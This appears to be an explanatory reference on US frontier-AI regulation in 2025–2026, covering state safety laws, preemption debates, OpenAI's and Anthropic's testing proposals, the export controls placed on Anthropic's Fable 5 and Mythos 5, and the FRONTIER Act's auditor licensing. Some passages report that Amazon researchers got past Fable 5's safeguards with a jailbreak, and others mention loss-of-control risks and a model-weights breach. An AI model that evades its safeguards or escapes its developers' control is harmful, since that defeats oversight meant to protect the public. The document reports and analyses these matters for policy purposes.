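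- Officials would identify the state laws they considered onerous, and states that kept such laws could lose federal money. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* names the broadband programme, the same lever that Cruz had tried to use.
- The administration would take steps towards federal preemption, as Baker Botts summarised it.

According to Moore & Van Allen, the planned preemption left some subjects to the states, including child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed part of Blackburn's complaint about the moratorium.

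A president can't preempt state law by executive order. OpenAI had written in a footnote to its March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress", and the National Law Review pointed out that opponents could use it against the administration. The order's effect therefore depended on the courts, money and whether states would back down.

Opposition again came from both parties. The Daily Upside reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a South Carolina Republican's letter opposing limits on state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his planned consumer protections, "We have a right to do this."

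Federal pressure did affect Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how the Justice Department joined a court challenge to the law in 2026. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it fully three days later. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. The Colorado law covered uses of AI, however, and the states that wanted frontier safety laws carried on. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds compulsory audits to the disclosure duties, in May 2026 despite the administration's warning to stand down, as Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* reported.

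### Reverse federalism

By then OpenAI had changed its approach. Lehane, interviewed in May 2026 for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, called the new one "reverse federalism". OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws, which together would work as a national standard even if Congress did nothing. He took the idea from the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists obtained nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing.

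Lehane said the reason was that in California, New York and Illinois, the question was not whether regulation would happen but "what kind". He also said that the state laws created "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier positions. In 2023 it called for licensing, which none of the three states adopted, and in March 2025 it called for a voluntary scheme.

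The strategy still led OpenAI to accept more than it had before. It endorsed the Illinois bill in mid-May, a month after Fortune's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) had described the two companies as opponents over the state's AI bills. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico he would have expected the company to try to remove the audits, and called its conduct in Illinois "a deliberate reset".

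Calvin was much more critical of OpenAI's conduct on the earlier laws, saying it had worked consistently to weaken SB 53 and had pressed Governor Hochul to cut the New York bill down to California's level. Lehane himself said his team had particular success through the two governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had outsized influence.

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress pass a law building on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 and preempting state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection and electricity. The blueprint called for enforceable penalties and said that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", whereas the March 2025 submission had asked for liability protection in return for volunteering.

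OpenAI wanted only limited requirements from the states in the meantime. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed three essential elements for state laws: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that additions risked "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Whistleblower protection, which is in SB 53, is on his list of federal requirements but not his list for states. Under this approach, OpenAI accepts the state laws as a minimum and tries to keep states from going further.

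Congress did not move quickly. Altman met the leaders of both parties in early June, but Semafor reported that the chances of passing any bill that year were shrinking by the day. Some Republicans did not want to give AI companies a victory, and many Democrats preferred to wait for the midterm elections.

### The case for a single light standard

Venture investors have argued longest that the patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes a start-up that must take engineers off its product each time another state passes a law. A large platform can hire more lawyers, but the start-up loses time it needs to win customers. The firm therefore wants Congress to set the rules on how developers design and build models. Its later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says the country need not choose between innovation and safety, and calls for one federal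 framework that protects people from AI harms and keeps competition open.

Market-oriented think tanks also object to the timing of state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed in 2024 that Congress declare a "learning period" in which states would hold off on regulating AI, because early rules tend to stay in force after the guesses behind them prove wrong.

Another argument against state laws is that the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for everyone, because a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. People in other states can't vote that state's legislators out. This is probably the hardest point for defenders of state laws to answer, since frontier risks are national by nature.

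People who make the argument about compliance costs seldom measure those costs, which weakens their argument. In its 2025 summary, OpenAI says that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot, but it gives no estimate. Courts need such figures because the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states, and judges may have to weigh a law's burden on that trade against its local benefits. In an essay on these cases, a16z concedes that judges "almost never have the data to do this well".

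Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, spends $2 million to comply with its first state law. If every other state copies that law and each copy adds $100,000 in filing and legal review, complying with all 50 costs $6.9 million. If every state instead requires different tests at $2 million each, the total is $100 million, a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. An estimate would therefore have to measure how far the laws differ, which affects the cost much more than how many there are. A start-up below the compute thresholds would pay nothing under either set of frontier laws, so Andreessen Horowitz's argument applies better to laws on the uses of AI, such as Colorado's, than to SB 53.

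### The case for letting states act

Opponents of preemption point out that Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Attorneys general enforce many of the state laws that a moratorium would have suspended, and they would have had no federal rule to enforce instead. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Semafor that until Congress acts, "you're going to have to have states do this in the meantime". The advocacy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the moratorium.

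OpenAI's blueprint supports the case against the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025. It praises states as laboratories and says Congress should now adopt their laws, but the ban would have prevented those laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all came or took their final form after the Senate voted on the ban.

If Calvin's account of OpenAI's lobbying is right and the company helped hold the California and New York laws down to their present level, the "emerging consensus" in its blueprint is partly its own work, and preemption would stop any state from going further. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum that states may exceed. That would let states keep experimenting but would not give developers the single set of rules they want. The same choice arose in drafting the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill.

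A reasonable compromise would preempt state laws only on risks that the federal law regulates, and only once the federal duties are in force. Unlike its 2025 position, OpenAI's 2026 position is fairly close to that.

### Campaign money

The companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political network that favours candidates who want a light national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Politico reported in May 2026 that the network had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores. Other committees, with backing from Meta and Google, had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

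In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Pledges, donations and spending differ, so these sums do not show which side spent more.

The spending shows that the donors considered these elections very important. Spending that much against one sponsor of an AI law may also discourage other legislators from sponsoring another. But the spending is much weaker evidence of which rules a donor would accept. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill while a network partly funded by its president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's law. His donation was personal, but legislators could still reasonably give OpenAI's endorsements less weight because of it.

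Anthropic's donation shows that the company would pay to elect people who favour regulation, but not that it would accept a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. It made the donation in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. A company might do both because it believes only binding rules can restrain its competitors, or because it prefers rules it has helped to write.

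## Proposals for compulsory testing, June 2026

In the first ten days of June 2026, President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, OpenAI asked Congress to make such tests compulsory, and Anthropic asked that the government be given the power to block dangerous models. Two days after Anthropic's request, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop the company's newest models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

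### Why disclosure no longer seemed enough

Anthropic spent 2025 promoting disclosure laws. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company now wanted more than disclosure. He argued that nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. In his account, disclosure would produce evidence, and legislators could write narrower and stricter laws once the dangers were clear.

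Amodei thinks that time has come, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced that spring. He says it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic importance. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that officials worried about Mythos models because they could find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

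Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic does benefit when people believe its product is uniquely powerful. But Dean Ball, who had raised catastrophic AI risks while working at the White House, also called them serious in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay that he said did not represent OpenAI's views. He recalled that only seven months earlier, a leaked draft executive order had dismissed such risk as a "purely speculative suspicion".

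A better reason for doubt is that Mythos is evidence about cyberattacks, while Anthropic wants compulsory tests for three other risks as well. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind. Anthropic also said in February that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders that a model had reached a danger threshold, yet in June it asked governments to act on the results of such tests. These positions are easiest to reconcile for cyberattacks, where a tester can check whether an intrusion worked, and much harder for biological weapons, where Anthropic's laboratory trial had been inconclusive.

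### The White House order

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review system. They would develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

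A developer could ask whether a model it was still building belonged in that group. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and officials would choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and utilities could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting technology executives to the signing. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found that the draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model; some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

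The reviews cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. A developer can tell on its own whether a model has crossed a compute threshold, but because the tests are classified, it may have to ask the NSA whether the model is covered.

Trump's order also states that its section on model reviews does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Ball argued that the order would create one anyway, because companies would be unwilling to release a model while officials objected. He had some evidence by the end of June, after OpenAI announced that it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

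### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published its framework with Amodei's essay. The table compares it with the disclosure proposal that the company had made eleven months earlier.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | About $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Models over 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
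| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms; models acting against their developer's intentions | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
| Publications | Safety framework; system card at release | The same, plus a risk report at least every six months |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Required within six months of the law's enactment, then regularly |
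| Incidents | No reporting duty | Report to a government agency within 15 days |
| Enforcement | Lying about compliance is illegal | Also fines that rise with global revenue, and options for blocking models |

Most of these changes make the proposal stricter, but some narrow it. The list of risks no longer includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version would have covered a company with $200 million in revenue and modest research spending, but the 2026 version would not, though Anthropic offered the 2025 figures only as examples.

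The six-monthly risk report would describe what a developer's models can do in each of the four areas, how someone might use those abilities to cause harm, and how much risk remains after safeguards. It would cover models the developer uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Anthropic adds that someone who reads only the public version should reach much the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the information. The company had already promised in its own policy to produce such reports every three to six months, so this duty would be less of a burden for it than for most rivals.

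An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the report without redactions, examine the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from hiring the least demanding evaluators.

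Anthropic's definition of an incident is broader than California's in one respect, because it includes theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. It still includes loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so, like California's, it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach a month later.

The security provisions would require defences against both outsiders and employees. That appears to go further than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, from which the company excluded sophisticated insiders in 2025. Developers would also hire people to try to break into their systems and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would have a channel for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on large numbers of their model's answers.

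### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Amodei writes that governments should block or reverse a release if a model does not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's framework is more tentative, and offers legislators a menu of ways to do this. An agency could act when it found one of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
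- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Legislators could let the agency impose these remedies itself or make it ask a court for them. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's draft bill that autumn required the agency to ask a court for remedies.

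Legislators could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of the risk. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary company whose model can carry out parts of a cyberattack, launches it with safeguards that its engineers doubt. The agency can intervene if the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, but not if the evaluator approves the safeguards, even if the agency's own experts disagree. This would protect companies from a hostile official but make the choice of evaluator very important.

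Harrow might also launch the model long before the evaluator reached a conclusion. Anthropic requires outside evaluation "regularly" and ties it to the latest risk report, not to each new release. A developer could publish its report in January, launch a more powerful model in February and wait until summer for an outside evaluation. Amodei's essay gives the impression that every frontier model must pass a test before the public can use it, but the framework does not clearly require one.

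### OpenAI's blueprint

On 3 June, a week before Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI posted its blueprint, which proposes a compulsory test before release. CAISI, the federal testing office, would evaluate the most capable models for dangerous abilities, check how well their safeguards worked and judge the risk of the finished product. Developers would have to assess risks from cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors.

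OpenAI wants CAISI to recommend improvements, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release a model, even after a bad result, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. In 2023 Altman told senators that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment. OpenAI has now returned to supporting compulsory testing but dropped the requirement to pass.

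Several other conditions would affect how much the test mattered in practice:

- The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI asks Congress to make it a permanent institution first, with more money, flexible hiring and access to classified computers.
- CAISI would have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.
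- Small updates would not need a new test.
- Federal agencies could not use a frontier system that nobody had evaluated, so a developer that went ahead after CAISI ran late might lose government customers for a time.

Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess large developers, looking first at their progress towards recursive self-improvement and at powerful models in internal use. These assessments could reveal dangers that a test before public release would miss. But the duty to report incidents would cover only deployed models, so it too would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

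Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could tell Harrow before the launch that its safeguards were inadequate. Harrow could publish that finding, explain why it disagreed and launch on schedule. Anthropic's plan might let Harrow launch before any outsider had examined the model, but officials could later force the company to restrict it. A legislator who wanted both an early warning and the power to act on it would have to combine the two proposals.

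There is a decent case for separating the test from the decision. If CAISI can't block anything, companies have less reason to hide information from it, and politicians have less reason to pressure its scientists. But the company with the most to lose from a delay would then decide what to do about the findings. Publishing them may not restrain it much, for the same reasons that disclosure laws do little about dangers to people who are not its customers.

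The deadline is a more practical weakness. Khan (2026), in a markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observed that the test would matter only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new releases. In June, CAISI looked unlikely to manage this. Ball wrote that senior officials had dismissed its new head within days of his appointment, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

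Khan also worried that SB 53 could disappear long before its replacement worked. Congress could displace state laws as soon as it passed a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI wants preemption once the federal framework is "in place", and a careful drafter could make preemption wait for working tests. Anthropic would permit preemption only if the federal law was at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. It also rejects any presumption that complying with the federal law frees a company from liability under state law.

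The other large American developers had mostly asked for less. In 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta had sought federal limits on state AI rules, and Microsoft's president had turned against the approval requirements he endorsed in 2023. Elon Musk had cautiously backed SB 1047, and his company xAI had signed only the safety chapter of Europe's code. These positions predate Mythos, so they are weak evidence of what the four companies would have accepted by mid-2026. That June, Google and Microsoft were working with Anthropic and Amazon on a voluntary project to develop common standards for jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards).

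### How far aircraft certification resembles AI testing

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, drugs and especially aircraft, and wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies a new aircraft design only after the manufacturer shows that it meets published standards, and airlines may not carry passengers on the aircraft until it is certified. This reference calls that kind of advance approval a licence, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposed one. Under Anthropic's framework the agency must find a violation before it can act, and under OpenAI's blueprint a developer may release a model even if its test is unfinished.

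Aircraft certification works because engineers can state what "safe" means and measure it. An airliner's wing must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. For any single failure that would destroy the aircraft, the usual target is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 3 million hours a year in total, so at that rate such a failure would occur about once in 333 years. Engineers can estimate the probability from how often individual parts fail and how likely they are to fail together.

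Nobody can make a similar calculation for a frontier model. Developers don't build models from parts with known failure rates, and a person who wants to misuse a model will keep rephrasing a request until something works, whereas a mechanical fault does not adapt to an aircraft's defences. Anthropic faced this problem with Fable 5, a public model it launched in the same week as Amodei's essay. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American and British governments, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past some of them within days. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

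AI testing does meet some of the other conditions. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, as with large airliners. Outside experts can examine a model before release, as they did with Fable 5. Developers can withdraw a model that they keep on their own servers, much as the FAA can ground a fleet, but no one can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Incident reports could eventually improve the rules for AI, as accident reports have improved aviation rules after each crash. However, the United States has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the manufacturer and the FAA.

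Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private evaluators. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the flight-control software. A new AI regulator would be easier to mislead, because it would lack the FAA's decades of experience and because AI models are less well understood than aircraft.

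The comparison therefore better supports Amodei's view that someone other than the developer should judge the risk than it supports confidence in the result. He calls the comparison the best analogy for the current stage of AI, but thinks later systems may need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos, 12 to 30 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a more powerful model for finding software flaws, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

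The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the letter followed Amazon's discovery. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the company included in a later account reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

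Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* before the letter's contents were known, and guessed that Commerce had relied on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's later note gives the actual grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation also lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

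Both powers exist, but Mayer Brown identified several ways in which Commerce had stretched them:

- It treated the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only model weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software.
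- It used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign national in the world.

Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department did not already have that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority. The legal challenge looks substantial, though the court may have little left to decide now that the order has been withdrawn.

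A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, supported them. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. They said in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

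Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, noted the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, CyberScoop reported. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hostility is less likely to be the whole explanation because the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas the order to Anthropic shut down products already in use.

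Anthropic's complaint was consistent with its request two days earlier for a government power to block models, though some people found it ironic. The company said it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and a private letter without specific reasons met none of those criteria. Under Anthropic's framework, officials would probably have needed an independent evaluator to confirm a significant risk of catastrophe before acting. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, could not have been that evaluator. Requiring independent confirmation would also have slowed the response, since Commerce acted within days of the discovery and an evaluator might have taken weeks. That delay would have been dangerous if the threat was as serious as officials feared.

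On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's method and sent the blocked requests to an older model. It had also agreed to give the government earlier access to its models, to work with officials on protocols for future ones and to report malicious activity. American export licences cannot restrain Chinese developers, and Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

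Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawfare argued that if the federal government was going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to set proper standards and a defined process. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

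## Independent audits and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, eight days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have the federal government license private auditors and would require the largest frontier developers to hire them. Obernolte and Trahan later moved its safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

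### Licensing the auditor instead of the developer

An agency that licenses developers has to judge every frontier model itself, so it needs staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do. Licensing auditors is a smaller job, because the agency decides which private organisations are competent and independent, and they examine the developers. Both versions of the plan call these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs).

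Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this idea before the bill existed. In their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, says its staff developed the IVO model. A Fathom writer backs the June draft in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the division of labour, in which specialists would compete to do the technical work and the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

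### From the June draft to the July bill

Both texts set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but much else changed in seven weeks.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Licensed auditor every six months for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed assessment at least every six months for "very large" developers; yearly audit, with no licence needed, for "large" and "very large" ones |
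| Licensing authority | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency suspension | No such power | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

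The July bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in three-year spending would have needed a licensed auditor under the draft but would need only the yearly audit under the bill. The bill also covers some companies that the draft missed, such as a start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI but has relatively little revenue.

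*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have directed CAISI to collect audit results and refer problems to the attorney general. But it also would have barred any government from using information a company gave CAISI under the same subsection to regulate that company, which could have undermined the audits. The July bill exempts assessment reports from public records requests but does not limit officials' use of them in this way.

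Unlike the California and New York laws, both versions count loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

### What the auditors would examine

The yearly audit and the six-monthly assessment check different things. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, has grown into a very large one. It promised in its safety framework to hold back a model until the safeguards passed a further test, then launched the model without the test. The yearly auditor would report the broken promise, and the attorney general could seek a fine because the bill requires Harrow to follow its framework.

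If Harrow had deleted the promise the night before the launch, the yearly auditor would have had no breach to report. The licensed assessor could still have called the safeguards inadequate, because it judges whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. The yearly audit thus adds an independent check to a disclosure law like SB 53, while the assessment addresses the weakness that a company can comply with such laws by promising little.

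To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the organisation has verified turn out to be insufficiently safe, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer ignored an adequate remedy. The yearly auditor would need only "demonstrated competence".

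Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays both its yearly auditor and its licensed assessors. It may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The bill has no such ban for assessors, so the Under Secretary would have to put one in the conflict-of-interest rules.

The yearly auditor and the licensed assessor both get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Harrow could make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking. Any restrictions Harrow placed on the assessor would have to be narrow, and the assessor would have to report any that materially limited its work.

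The licensed assessor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Harrow could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Harrow would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who thought Harrow had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

If the assessor delivered a critical report on 1 March, Harrow would have until 15 March to say what it would do about each recommendation. The assessor would have another week to say whether that was enough, and Harrow would have to forward the opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 March.

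However, the U.S. House version does not plainly require developers to carry out the recommendations. It fines a developer that fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but does not expressly fine one that responds inadequately. Two other provisions might fill this gap. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer to the auditors. Without such rules, Harrow could admit that its assessor was dissatisfied and keep selling the model, as it could after a poor result on a CAISI test under OpenAI's blueprint.

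### The emergency power

If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to suspend the model. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so the power, read literally, covers any such risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A developer would argue for the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and Congress would do well to clarify the definition before a court has to.

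The Secretary would have to state reasons, notify Congress within three days and normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic received no such process in June. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one, which could last 45 days. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

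The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the improvised use of export controls, but it may be incomplete. Commerce had justified those controls partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and it could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

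### Which state laws would survive

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said these included a California law on publishing summaries of training data. The July bill covers fewer subjects and probably spares that law, since the summaries are mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk. But the draft's preemption would have expired after three years, while the bill's would not.

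The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, even though the word "new" might seem to protect laws already in force.

The preemption section also sets no starting date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first yearly auditor. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce a company's safety framework that day, and no federal duty would have replaced it until 2028. A sentence delaying preemption until the federal duties began would fix this.

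In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan had less need of a compromise. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would:

- preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one;
- require developers to report more kinds of safety incident;
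- add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement.

A federal minimum of this kind would not give developers the single national rule they want, and somebody would have to decide which law is stricter. New York's law and the July bill set the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but New York's list of incidents is shorter, which makes the state law weaker on that measure.

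### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026 with OpenAI's endorsement, is the closest state equivalent to the federal plan because it requires outside audits. California started with laws about auditors. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, neither of which requires developers to have an audit.

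AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past year, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. SB 813 lets auditors that prove their expertise in assessing AI risks gain a higher status as state-designated independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must report every year on their methods and funding.

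Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster and open the register in 2027. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November on further measures, including independent checks of frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

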